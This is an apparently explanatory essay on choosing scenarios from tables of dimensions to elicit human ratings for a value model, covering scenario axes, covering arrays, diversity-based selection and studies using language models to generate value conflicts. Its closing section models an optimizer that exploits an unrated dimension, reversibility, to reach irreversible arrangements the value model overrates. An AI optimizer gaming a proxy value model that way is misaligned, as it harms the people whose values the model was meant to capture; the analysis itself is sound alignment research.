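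Reversibility would easily fit in the example. Adding it as a fifth dimension with two levels would raise the number of pairs from 54 to 78. The difficulty is in thinking of it. The Norwegian planners needed the events in Crimea to show them what was missing, and even with that warning from outside Norway, they took about four years to change the table. Learning from events in this way may be acceptable for defence planning, but it would protect a value model poorly if the first sign of a missing dimension came after an optimizer had already made an arrangement irreversible.

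## Reducing the table to a few scenarios

Even after the exclusions, a morphological field usually contains far more combinations than anyone will read. Most foresight projects end with three to five written scenarios, because people find it hard to compare more than that. A questionnaire might have room for nine. The most common way to reduce the number is to build the scenarios on only two of the dimensions.

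### Two axes and four stories

In the scenario axes method, also called the 2×2 matrix, a group lists the dimensions that could shape the future of its subject and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. It then picks two contrasting levels for each of the top two dimensions and writes a story for each of the four combinations. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) gives an example about the landscape of New England over the next 50 years. One axis was how connected society is (local or global), and the other was how much innovation and planning goes into the use of natural resources (low or high).

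In *The current state of scenario development* (2007), Bishop, Hines and Collins credit the technique to Pierre Wack, who worked at the oil company Shell in the 1970s. Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden popularized it in books in the 1990s, and it is also named after Global Business Network, a consultancy. Bishop and his co-authors count more than two dozen ways to develop scenarios, but say this one is so dominant that most practitioners don't know about the others.

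Shell became known for its scenarios after the 1973 oil embargo, because its leadership had already worked through a story in which producers restricted supply. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a simplified version of that exercise with two axes: whether the oil producers' cartel stays coordinated and whether the Middle East goes to war. It examines only two of the four outcomes, a war followed by an embargo and a peace in which the cartel splits and growth continues, and omits the other two as less insightful. This is reasonable for a planner, but the two stories it keeps differ on both axes. If people rated only these two, nobody could tell whether the cartel or the war caused a difference in the ratings.

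Practitioners don't agree on what the axes are for. In *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) spent two years observing professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The axes are supposed to align people with different views of the future, but the futurists interpreted the axes themselves in three different ways, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" or a "foundation". The difference could matter for a questionnaire, because a backbone stays in the finished story and a scaffold does not. If the writers drift away from the axes, the text may no longer have the levels that the designer recorded for it, and the value model will learn from wrong labels.

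In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) also found two readings of the matrix within a single school of scenario planning, which they call "grid or frames" in their subtitle. Taken at face value, a grid is a pair of scales, so a future can lie anywhere between the extremes, while frames are separate ways of looking at a situation, with nothing in between. A designer who wants to predict ratings for moderate futures from ratings of the four corners needs the grid reading, and the ratings must also change steadily along each scale.

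### Where the other dimensions go

The axes fix two dimensions. The writers can either keep the others the same in all four stories or vary them with the axes. Seeve and Vilkkumaa say writers usually vary them, filling them in intuitively based on how they would interact with the ends of the axes.

Suppose the designer of the 81 futures gives the highest ranks to who takes decisions and the pace of change. If the other two dimensions follow the axes, the four stories might look like this:

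| Who takes decisions | Pace of change | How wealth is shared | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected assemblies | Slow | Equal shares | Mostly in person |
| Elected assemblies | Fast | Whatever markets yield | Mostly in person |
| Automated systems | Slow | Equal shares | Mostly through machines |
| Automated systems | Fast | Whatever markets yield | Mostly through machines |

Each story is coherent, but contact now changes whenever the decision-maker does. Suppose people don't mind automated decisions, but would take three points off any future in which they mostly deal with machines. The last two stories then get ratings three points lower, and it is impossible to tell from the answers which change was responsible. A value model with a standard penalty on large weights would attribute 1.5 points of the drop to each. It would then score a future with elected assemblies and machine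 contact 1.5 points too high.

Keeping the other dimensions fixed avoids this confusion. If every story has a guaranteed minimum and mixed contact, any difference in the ratings must come from the axes. However, the answers then give no information about wealth or contact.

Either way, the designer never asks about steady change or appointed experts. A future with appointed experts, steady change, a guaranteed minimum and mixed contact is arguably the most ordinary of the 81, yet it differs from all four stories in the table on every dimension. Critics of scenario axes similarly argue, according to Seeve and Vilkkumaa, that two axes can produce obvious or simplistic scenarios and that extremes polarize people's thinking. When there are many dimensions, it can also be too hard to work out in one's head how the rest follow from the two axes.

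The ranking can hide dimensions too. van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster (2007), in *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty*, observed futurists in the Dutch public sector between 2001 and 2005. When the futurists treated some uncertainties as serious risks, they often dismissed others as harmless. In one recorded conversation, a futurist admitted that nobody knew the effects on health and ecosystems very well. A colleague proposed relying on the official European norm instead. When told that this didn't solve the problem, he replied that at least "we have got rid of that very large uncertainty". The effects were still uncertain, but the study no longer had a dimension for them.

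### Four stories as a way to change minds

Defenders of scenario axes can answer that the technique was never meant to sample a space evenly. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, review the tradition that scenario axes belong to. They think a good method should challenge participants' current thinking in a non-threatening setting and help them find strategies that work acceptably whatever happens. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* similarly presents the matrix as a way to test whether a policy works under a range of conditions.

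By this standard, four stories can be enough. A manager who has thought through an oil embargo has gained something, even if five things changed at once in the story and nobody knows which mattered most. It is less clear whether scenario planning reliably has this effect. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether it counters biases such as tunnel vision.

The defence doesn't apply to a questionnaire. Four ratings can determine at most four unknowns, and even the simplest value model for the 81 futures has nine. A respondent might gain a much broader view of the future, but the value model uses only the ratings.

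### A covering array with nine rows

Software testers have the same problem with large tables. If a program must support three browsers, three operating systems, three languages and three payment methods, there are 81 configurations. Testing all of them may take too long, but changing one setting at a time can miss bugs that appear only when two particular settings are combined.

Testers therefore use covering arrays. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of levels for any t settings occurs at least once. Testers who use strength 2, called pairwise testing, are betting that most bugs depend on only one or two settings.

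For the table of futures, a covering array of strength 2 needs only nine rows:

| | Who takes decisions | How wealth is shared | Pace of change | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elected assemblies | Equal shares | Slow | Mostly in person |
| 2 | Elected assemblies | Guaranteed minimum | Steady | Mostly through machines |
| 3 | Elected assemblies | Whatever markets yield | Fast | Mixed |
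| 4 | Appointed experts | Equal shares | Steady | Mixed |
| 5 | Appointed experts | Guaranteed minimum | Fast | Mostly in person |
| 6 | Appointed experts | Whatever markets yield | Slow | Mostly through machines |
| 7 | Automated systems | Equal shares | Fast | Mostly through machines |
| 8 | Automated systems | Guaranteed minimum | Slow | Mixed |
| 9 | Automated systems | Whatever markets yield | Steady | Mostly in person |

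This is the perfect cover from the k-center discussion, with its levels written out. Eight rows could not include all 54 pairs, because the first two columns alone have nine combinations.

Exclusions make the array slightly longer. If elected assemblies cannot keep up with fast change, row 3 must be removed, and covering its other five pairs takes two new rows. The first new row could combine elected assemblies, markets, steady change and mixed contact, and the second could combine appointed experts, markets, fast change and mixed contact. The array then needs at least ten rows.

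Covering arrays grow very slowly as the table gets larger. Ten three-level dimensions produce 59,049 futures, and 15 queries are enough to include all 405 pairs of levels. But only 1,161 futures differ from a given query on three dimensions or fewer, so at most 17,415 futures are that close to any of the 15 queries. The rest, more than two thirds of the total, differ from every query on at least four dimensions. Fifteen ratings are also too few to fit even a value model that just adds up the effects of the levels, which would have 21 unknowns.

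### Effects that the nine ratings hide

Each row of the nine-row array contains four triples of levels, so the array includes only 36 of the 108 triples. One of the 72 missing triples is automated systems, wealth as markets yield it, and fast change. All three of its pairs occur: automated systems with markets in row 9, automated systems with fast change in row 7, and markets with fast change in row 3. People might accept any two of these together but object to all three, because nobody could help those who lost out before the next change arrived. If combining all three lowers a future's rating by five points, none of the nine ratings reflects it. An otherwise perfect value model would then score the three futures that contain this triple, out of 81, five points too high.

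An array of strength 3 would include the missing triples, but it needs 27 queries. These can contain each of the 108 triples exactly once.

Covering every pair of levels also gives less protection than it seems to. A tester who runs a configuration with a bug usually sees the program fail, but a rating is a single number, and the levels responsible for it have to be inferred through the value model. Suppose values add up, except that automated systems and fast change together lower the rating by an extra 4.5 points. Only row 7 contains both, so only its rating falls. An additive model can still fit all nine ratings exactly, which hides the error. The fitted model makes each of the four levels in row 7 look 1.5 points worse than it really is, relative to the other levels of the same dimension.

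The model therefore attributes part of the problem to equal shares and machine contact, which have nothing to do with it. The 16 futures that share no level with row 7 score 1.5 points too high. The error is larger for the four futures that have automated systems and fast change but neither of the other two levels in row 7, which score 3 points too high.

Estimating a separate effect for every pair would require at least 33 ratings: one for the baseline, eight for the single levels and 24 for the pairs. With only nine ratings, the nine-row array is the best choice if the effects of the values roughly add up. A designer who suspects that particular pairs or triples matter would benefit from a few extra queries on them, since the array can't be used to identify which ones matter.

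### Scenarios chosen for maximum difference

Foresight researchers have their own algorithms for choosing scenarios from a table. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) developed Scenario Diversity Analysis in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* to address two faults in scenario sets. One is conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual, and the other is imbalance, where a set arbitrarily mixes cautious scenarios with extreme ones. The method takes a list of dimensions and levels and finds the set of feasible scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible. The team applied it to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found that the storylines were not maximally diverse.

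Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) later used the method in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* to assess six major sets of global scenarios. The sets did relatively well. The results also raised the question of a trade-off between covering more of the space and adding scenarios that partly repeat the others.

The table of 81 futures shows why such a trade-off exists. A simple objective is to

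maximize the sum, over all pairs of scenarios p and q in S, of d(p, q)

where d is the number of dimensions on which two scenarios differ. Three scenarios can differ on everything, which gives the highest possible total, 12 out of 12. A fourth has to repeat a level on every dimension, because each dimension has only three, so the best total is 20 out of 24. For nine scenarios it is 108 out of 144, which the nine-row array achieves. The share of comparisons in which two scenarios have the same level rises from zero to 17% to 25%.

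Repeating the same levels across futures takes time that a planner may not have, but it's essential for a value model. If three futures differ on every dimension, their ratings don't show which dimension people cared about. In the nine-row array, three futures have elected assemblies, and their other levels balance out, so their average rating can be compared with the averages for appointed experts and automated systems.

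The result also depends on how the designer measures difference. Suppose that slow and fast change are two steps apart, with steady change one step from each, and that the other dimensions work the same way. The four most different scenarios then use only the ends of each scale, with two scenarios at each end, and the distances between all pairs add up to 32 steps. Including the middle level of each dimension would reduce this total to 28. Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that methods that maximize distance may leave out levels that the people who built the table thought relevant and plausible.

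Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, try to make the choice less sensitive to such decisions. They look for a small, highly diverse set of scenarios, while allowing for uncertainty about how people framed the dimensions and what they would count as different. CGIAR, a partnership of agricultural research centres, has used the method for regional scenarios about food security, livelihoods and environmental change. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, take a related approach that also favours scenarios in which a proposed policy fails.

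### The Aalto method

Seeve and Vilkkumaa's method ensures that every level appears in at least one scenario. Experts first rate the consistency of each pair of levels from −3 (strongly inconsistent) to +3 (strongly consistent), rather than excluding pairs outright. The consistency of a combination is the average rating of all its pairs.

In their example of an electricity company, a market with traditional competitors, few customers switching supplier, and gradual digital change scores 3 because all three pairs have the top rating. If newcomers from other industries replace the traditional competitors, two of the ratings drop to −3 and the average falls to −1.

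Averaging prevents a single doubtful judgement from removing thousands of combinations, but it can also leave in a combination that contains a real contradiction. A combination of ten levels has 45 pairs, so one rating of −3 in place of 0 lowers the average by less than 0.07. Seeve and Vilkkumaa suggest a rating of minus infinity where one contradiction should be enough to exclude a combination.

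The program then keeps the most consistent combinations, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 of them, and chooses the final scenarios as follows:

1. Every level that occurs among the remaining combinations must appear in at least one chosen scenario.
2. The set should be as small as possible.
3. Among sets of that size, the least consistent scenario should be as consistent as possible. If there is a tie, the program compares the second least consistent, and so on.

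This is a set-cover problem that doesn't use distances. The chosen scenarios tend to differ because a few scenarios can cover every level only if they rarely repeat one. At least K scenarios are needed, where K is the number of levels in the longest list. The program minimizes total weight. To put size ahead of consistency, it gives each scenario a weight greater than K and at most K + 1, with lower weights for more consistent scenarios. The total weight of K scenarios is at most K(K + 1), and the total for K + 1 scenarios is always greater, so the program never adds a scenario just to improve consistency.

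The full electricity example has six dimensions, 21 levels and 1,728 combinations. The method covers all 21 levels with four scenarios. One scenario shares no level with the other three, and no two scenarios share more than one level.

With no exclusions, three scenarios can cover every level in the table of 81. The next table compares such a set with the earlier ones, and its last column gives the covering radius, counted in dimensions.

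| Set | Queries | Levels included (of 12) | Pairs (of 54) | Triples (of 108) | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario axes, other dimensions fixed | 4 | 6 | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Scenario axes, other dimensions follow | 4 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Three scenarios that share no level | 3 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Nine-row covering array | 9 | 12 | 54 | 36 | 1 |

The set of three scenarios has half the covering radius of scenario axes and uses one query fewer. Each of a future's four levels comes from one of the three scenarios, so at least two must come from the same scenario. But if the designer can make only three or four queries, the answers can show whether people like those particular futures and reveal very little about why.

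### Emergency planning in Finland

The main test of the method was a 2017 project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps essential production and infrastructure running in a crisis. A project group and outside experts developed scenarios for 2030. They chose ten dimensions with four levels each, which gives about a million combinations and 720 pairs to rate. The program kept the 10,000 most consistent combinations, about 1% of the total.

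Four scenarios would have covered all 40 levels, but the client wanted five, including some with levels that might not appear in any of the 10,000. The group therefore didn't use the set-cover solution and picked its scenarios by hand, using a map that places similar combinations close together. The map gives extra weight to rare levels, so a level found in 1% of the remaining combinations adds 50 times as much to the squared distance as a level found in half of them.

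Reducing ten dimensions to a flat map loses a lot of information. The two directions shown accounted for about 31% of the variation, and most of the difference between the third and fifth scenarios was in the part the map left out. To help with this, the software displays the levels of any combination the user clicks.

Participants liked not having to choose the two most important dimensions at the start. Other organizations, including Shell, have since used the method. But the Finnish project is better evidence that the method is practical than that its scenarios were good, because the feedback came from informal discussions and nobody compared the scenarios with ones from another method.

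The calculations are fast enough for a workshop. In tests with 14 dimensions of four levels each, a laptop found the most consistent of the 268 million combinations in under ten seconds. The number of ratings that people have to provide limits the size of the table. Seeve and Vilkkumaa put the practical maximum at 10 to 15 dimensions with four levels each, which requires 720 to 1,680 ratings.

### Plausible futures tend to resemble one another

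A small example from the same paper shows how choosing for spread can reduce plausibility. It uses only three of the electricity company's dimensions, and the two most consistent combinations score 3 and 2.67. The method instead picks four combinations that score 2.33 each, because together they include every level. Another set also includes every level and both of the top combinations, but its two weakest members score only 2.

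Filtering for plausibility can also make the futures less useful for learning about values. If experts think that automated decisions go with machine contact, most of the remaining futures will have both or neither, which makes their effects hard to separate. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 across the queries, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. The filter first removes the futures that break the pattern, which would be the most informative.

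Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025), who have no connection with the Aalto method, build such patterns into their approach in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*. Every dimension is a continuous scale, and experts estimate how strongly each pair of dimensions is correlated. Ten dimensions require only 45 estimates, compared with the 720 ratings in the Finnish project. The method then places scenarios along the principal components, the directions in which the dimensions vary most when taken together. This efficiently describes the main ways the future might turn out. But along any one direction, the dimensions all change together in a fixed pattern, so two scenarios at opposite ends have the same problem as two stories in which contact follows the decision-maker.

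Optimization can still improve on the older techniques by the criteria used in foresight. In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) compared an optimized set of scenarios with scenario matrices, standard archetypes and clustering. They used Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a simulation in which households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The optimized scenarios were more diverse, plausible and comprehensive than the others. This is somewhat expected, since the team designed the method to produce those qualities. Plausibility is also much easier to judge in a simulation with known rules than for a society decades from now.

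Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, counts an outcome as plausible if a chain of events could lead to it. The user describes the starting situation, the possible events and what each actor wants. Every action must serve the actor's own aims, directly or indirectly, or respond to what another actor did. The program then returns one scenario for each combination of outcomes it can reach within a set number of events.

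One example started from the situation on 1 January 2021, and each outcome specified which pairs of six countries were at war. There are 15 pairs, each either at war or not, so 32,768 combinations are conceivable. The program could reach eight of them within five events and 11 within seven. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each appeared in the five-event set. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat this as an illustration rather than a test, which is fair, since they already knew what had happened when they wrote the rules.

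Polyscene makes explicit that plausibility depends on who can act and what they want, which consistency ratings leave vague. Experts who rate a combination as implausible are usually thinking of governments, companies and voters as they are now. An optimizer with enough influence over events would be a new actor with a new aim, which is to get a high score from the value model. It might bring about combinations that nobody else had reason to pursue. If the plausibility filter removed those combinations from the questionnaire, the value model has no ratings of them.

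## Language models that write scenarios from a table of values

Practical scenario tables are small because people have to judge the pairs of values and write the stories by hand. A language model can write a page about any combination in seconds, which makes tables with thousands of entries usable, though someone still has to check what the model writes.

### From a cell to a page of text

The basic method inserts the labels of one cell into a fixed set of instructions. For the table of 81 futures, the designer might give the model "appointed experts, guaranteed minimum, fast change, mixed contact" and ask for a 300-word description of an ordinary week, without praise or criticism. A program repeats this for every cell, and a person or a second model checks that each text matches its labels.

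*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) crossed 23 kinds of social dilemma with 10 kinds of relationship, such as partner or coworker. A language model wrote three requests for a moral judgement for every combination, 690 in total, and two people checked a random sample of 100.

The model has to invent everything the table leaves open. A page about elected assemblies will probably mention an election, which implies that voters can change course. A page about automated systems may not mention any way to change course. Reversibility would then be confounded with who takes decisions, as human contact was in the scenario-axes example. The designer could fix this by randomly choosing which assumption the model should make, but only for features that someone has thought of.

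### Over 410,000 questions from 3,307 values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a far larger table to look for flaws in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI models should behave. A specification may tell a model to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping with anything dangerous, without making clear which principle takes priority when they conflict. The team wanted many such conflicts.

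A morphological field has a separate list of levels for each dimension. Here, one list of 3,307 values supplies both the rows and the columns, and each cell is a pair of values. The procedure had four steps:

1. Draw 150,000 pairs at random.
2. For each pair, have a language model write a question from a user to an AI assistant that forces a trade-off between the two values.
3. Have it write two more versions, each leaning heavily towards one of the values.
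4. Discard refusals and incomplete texts.

For example, "task adherence" and "business optimization" became a request from a user who has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Step 3 was meant to make the questions harder, because an assistant can often answer a neutral question blandly without frustrating anyone.

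Three versions of each of the 150,000 questions would make 450,000, and over 410,000 remained after step 4. The team split the writing about equally among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 because it had noticed that each model has its own style and tends to choose certain topics.

### Scoring the answers and removing near-copies

Twelve leading models of the time answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Asking a judge model for a numerical score tends to give inconsistent results, so Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale for each value in each question. The scale described seven possible answers, from one that extremely opposes the value (0) to one that extremely favours it (6). A judge model then matched each real answer to a point on the scale. The measure of disagreement was

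D = the larger of two standard deviations, one for the twelve scores on each value

If six models score 1 on a value and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2. The team set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which at least two models must differ by three or more points to reach. A single model can push the standard deviation past the threshold only if its score is far from the others. If eleven models score 6, for example, the twelfth has to score 0, since a score of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.38.

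The team removed near-copies by running farthest-first selection on embeddings of the questions, stopping when the next question was within 0.4 of one already selected. This left about 300,000 questions. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of them, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. A second, weighted selection multiplied distances by D, so that a contentious question was more likely to be kept than a similar one on which the models agreed. The final high-disagreement set had 43,960 questions.

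The team calls its method k-center selection, although the objective it describes is dispersion. The cut-off of 0.4 matters more than the name, because two questions at about that distance can still be very similar. In the paper's example, both users have a son and a daughter and are weighing a start-up job with 70- to 80-hour weeks against time with their children. A language model may answer two such questions differently, but a human respondent would feel that they were answering the same question twice.

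### Disagreement and violations of the specification

OpenAI's specification was the only detailed one available to the public, so the team checked OpenAI's five models against it. Three judge models read the specification, a question and an answer. The team flagged an answer if most judges found that it broke the specification or that its compliance was unclear. The table gives results for 1,000 questions from each of three sets.

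| Result for the five OpenAI models | All questions | High disagreement among the 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The rise in the second row is partly automatic, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. They are also more likely to include a good one, so the rise in the last row is more surprising. The team attributes it to questions that have no acceptable answer because the specification contradicts itself or is too vague. In the OpenAI set, all five models failed on 0.7% of the questions with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

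I would trust the trend more than the percentages. Pairs of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and if one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. In a post accompanying the paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' disagreements may partly come from differences in training rather than gaps in the specification. Disagreement also cannot reveal a flaw that all the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under their specification they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

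### A list taken from conversations with Claude

The 3,307 values come from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The paper started with 700,000 conversations between users and Anthropic's model Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required interpretation rather than just facts. Claude then named the values each answer expressed. Human reviewers found that these values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

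Some values on the list were far more common than others. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, whereas three-quarters of the values appeared in fewer than 0.04%. This didn't bias the draw of pairs, because "helpfulness" and "filial piety" had the same chance of selection. But the draw couldn't include values missing from the table. The table leaves out values that Claude never expressed, as well as those that came up in only one or a few conversations, which Huang and colleagues removed to protect users' privacy.

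One limitation that Zhang and colleagues list is that the values lean towards those Claude expresses most strongly. They add that most of the judges were Claude models. Claude also wrote about two-thirds of the questions, so one family of models had a large influence on what the study could find.

The list would be a worse fit for described futures. More than half of the value mentions were practical or concerned knowledge and reasoning, which makes sense for an assistant that mostly helps with cognitive tasks. The list includes some political values, such as "national sovereignty", but only because they came up in a chat. Huang and colleagues also extracted 2,483 values that users stated explicitly, which would be a better starting point for a questionnaire. But the most common were "authenticity", "efficiency" and "clarity", so even this list mostly reflects what people want from a chatbot.

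### Under 3% of the pairs

The number of possible pairs is

3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471

so the 150,000 pairs are 2.7% of the total. One question for every pair would require about 36 times as many. The team didn't attempt triples, of which there are about six billion.

Coverage depends heavily on the level of detail. Huang and colleagues sorted the values into 266 clusters. If these were all the same size, the random draw would miss only about 1.4% of the pairs of different clusters.

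| Space | Size | Share included in the random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 3,307 | practically all |
| Pairs of different clusters | 35,245 | about 99% |
| Pairs of values | 5,466,471 | 2.7% |
| Triples of values | about 6 billion | none by design |

Each value appears in about 91 of the pairs on average. That is enough if a model's choices depend on one fixed strength for each value, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In an Alignment Forum post, a researcher named Tim tested this assumption using the 43,960 high-disagreement questions. He fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each AI model's scores, with an extra term for questions that lean towards one value. On held-out questions, the fitted model correctly predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 62.4% for o4-mini, where chance is 50%. Sparse coverage of pairs was therefore sufficient for some models, but for others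 the result may depend on the particular pair or the wording, or there may be a lot of noise.

There are also fewer than 3,307 distinct values. When Tim asked a language model to merge labels that meant nearly the same thing, 3,302 labels became 2,940. Tim also found some labels hard to interpret without reading the questions behind them, which is a problem for reporting results such as a preference for "legal justice" over "experience sharing".

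### Letting the user supply the values

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) presents ConflictScope, a program that takes a supplied list of values and writes scenarios in which two of them conflict. It has a language model play the user, and ranks the values by how the tested model responds. In open-ended conversations, models gave less weight to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as user autonomy, than they did in multiple-choice tests. Question format probably has a similar effect on people, so a questionnaire designer should test more than one.

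When the list of values is short, scenarios can cover nearly every pair. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran ConflictScope on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. These values form 2,145 pairs. The team dropped 116 pairs whose two descriptions had similar embeddings, because it is hard to write a conflict between near-synonyms, and generated 20 scenarios for each of the other 2,029. Quality filters then removed almost three-quarters of the scenarios, leaving 11,188.

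The study therefore attempted 95% of its pairs, and its final set has less than a thirtieth as many scenarios as Zhang and colleagues produced. But 95% of the pairs among 66 values may cover less of what matters than 2.7% of the pairs among 3,307. Choosing the values by hand also brings back the problem of the scenario table, since a value that nobody included gets no scenarios. Zhang and colleagues discarded only refusals and incomplete texts at this stage, so the study's high rejection rate suggests that some of their questions may not contain much of a conflict.

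### How alike model-written scenarios are

Given open-ended prompts, language models write much the same story again and again. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a list of just 11. Over half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. In the one model with public training data, only about 4% of the stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words, so the repetition doesn't simply reflect the training data.

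A table helps with this because each cell requires different content, but it controls only what it lists. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories that people and ten models had written from the same prompts. When human judges were given one model's story and asked whether another model's story or a human's was closer to it, they picked the model's 91% of the time. Asking the models to avoid the obvious and raising the randomness of their output made little difference. We should expect scenarios written from a table's cells to be similar in the same way wherever the cells leave details open.

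*Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier research finding that AI-written stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy, single-threaded plots. In a scenario about a possible future, over-explaining the theme signals to respondents what they should think of that future, and a tidy ending can make a bad arrangement seem to have worked out.

Models also refuse to write some scenarios. Zhang and colleagues report that their dataset has too few questions about genuine biological and chemical dangers because safety measures blocked many of the requests. If a model refused to write the worst futures or softened them, the value model would have no ratings of those futures, which an optimizer should avoid.

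*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare check of generated scenarios against real events. A language model wrote 8,356 scenarios about what could go wrong with AI agents at work, using 2,078 job tasks and a framework of how harm can arise. The team then added 233 real incidents and documented failures, and sorted everything into 15 categories. One category, geopolitical and security risks, contained real incidents but no generated scenarios. The likely reason is that each prompt covered only one job task, so more scenarios from the same prompts would probably not have filled the gap.

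### If people answered

Zhang and colleagues tested models and did not ask any people what they prefer. Human feedback is something they suggest for future work. Their method would need several changes to serve a value model:

- **The biased versions would be leading questions.** They show whether an AI model gives in to a user with strong opinions. In a survey, they would push respondents towards an answer.
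- **Disagreement would mean something else.** Two models trained on one specification ought to agree, so a difference between them suggests a flaw. Two people may disagree because they want different things. Disagreement may still help in choosing later questions, but it isn't an error to fix.
- **The number of questions would have to fall.** If each person answered 20 questions, a single answer to each of the 410,000 would take 20,500 people.

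*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) worked at a more realistic scale. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 generated prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They ranked four chatbot replies to each prompt, rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, scores based on the criteria correctly predicted, a little over 60% of the time, which of two new replies an individual would prefer. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. A value model built from such data would predict average opinion better than it would predict any one person's.

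In most other recent work, people check the scenarios but don't specify what they want. In *D2VBench* (2026), annotators marked generated dilemmas as qualified or unqualified. For *RoleCDE* (2026), four people rated how clear the conflict was in each of 7,957 groups of dilemmas and found most of the conflicts clear. Such checks are useful because readers don't always see the value the designer intended. Annotators for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) could usually tell which option a value favoured. But when two pieces of advice recommended the same option for different reasons, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

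Language models cannot safely replace human readers either. In the workplace study, a language model rated all 8,356 scenarios, and 45 workers gave 450 ratings covering 100 of them. The workers' ratings averaged 2.96 out of 5 for originality and 4.03 for plausibility, while the model's averaged 1.80 and 4.81. Respondents may also react to AI authorship. Some participants in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) said they no longer valued the stories they had read once they learned AI had written them.

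*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a value model of described futures. GPT-4 wrote short scenarios, averaging 342 words, about harms from AI in the United States about five years ahead, such as political manipulation. Members of the public rated how severe, widespread and plausible the harms were, and suggested remedies. The 31 remedies for political manipulation can be combined in just over two billion ways. To evaluate a combination, a language model rewrites the scenarios as if those remedies were in force, and a model aligned with the public's ratings then scores the new versions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates, searches for the combination with the best balance of reduced harm, low cost and public support.

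When reducing harm had the most weight, the search adopted a large and varied set of policies. That could be because more policies would reduce harm, or because each one gives the language model another reassuring thing to write about. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and that policymakers should use the results only to decide what to examine further. The search rejected combinations that led to implausible stories, but these were fewer than one in a thousand, and the model that rated harm also judged plausibility.

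## Optimization along a dimension that no question varied

The table of 81 futures leaves out reversibility, which an optimizer may be free to change. Adding numbers to the example shows how much harm this omission can do.

### Exact on all 81 descriptions

Suppose each of the four listed dimensions adds 0, 1 or 2 points to a future's value, depending on its level, for a listed total of 0 to 8. Being able to reverse the arrangement adds another 6 points. Respondents read the 81 descriptions, assume that voters can undo whatever they come to dislike, and rate each future at its listed total plus 6.

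Reversible arrangements can reach a listed total of at most 5, while irreversible ones can reach 8, because some of the best levels are too hard to sustain when any election can overturn them.

| Listed total | Combinations | Predicted value | True value if reversible | True value if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | cannot be achieved | 6 |
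| 7 | 4 | 13 | cannot be achieved | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 14 | cannot be achieved | 8 |

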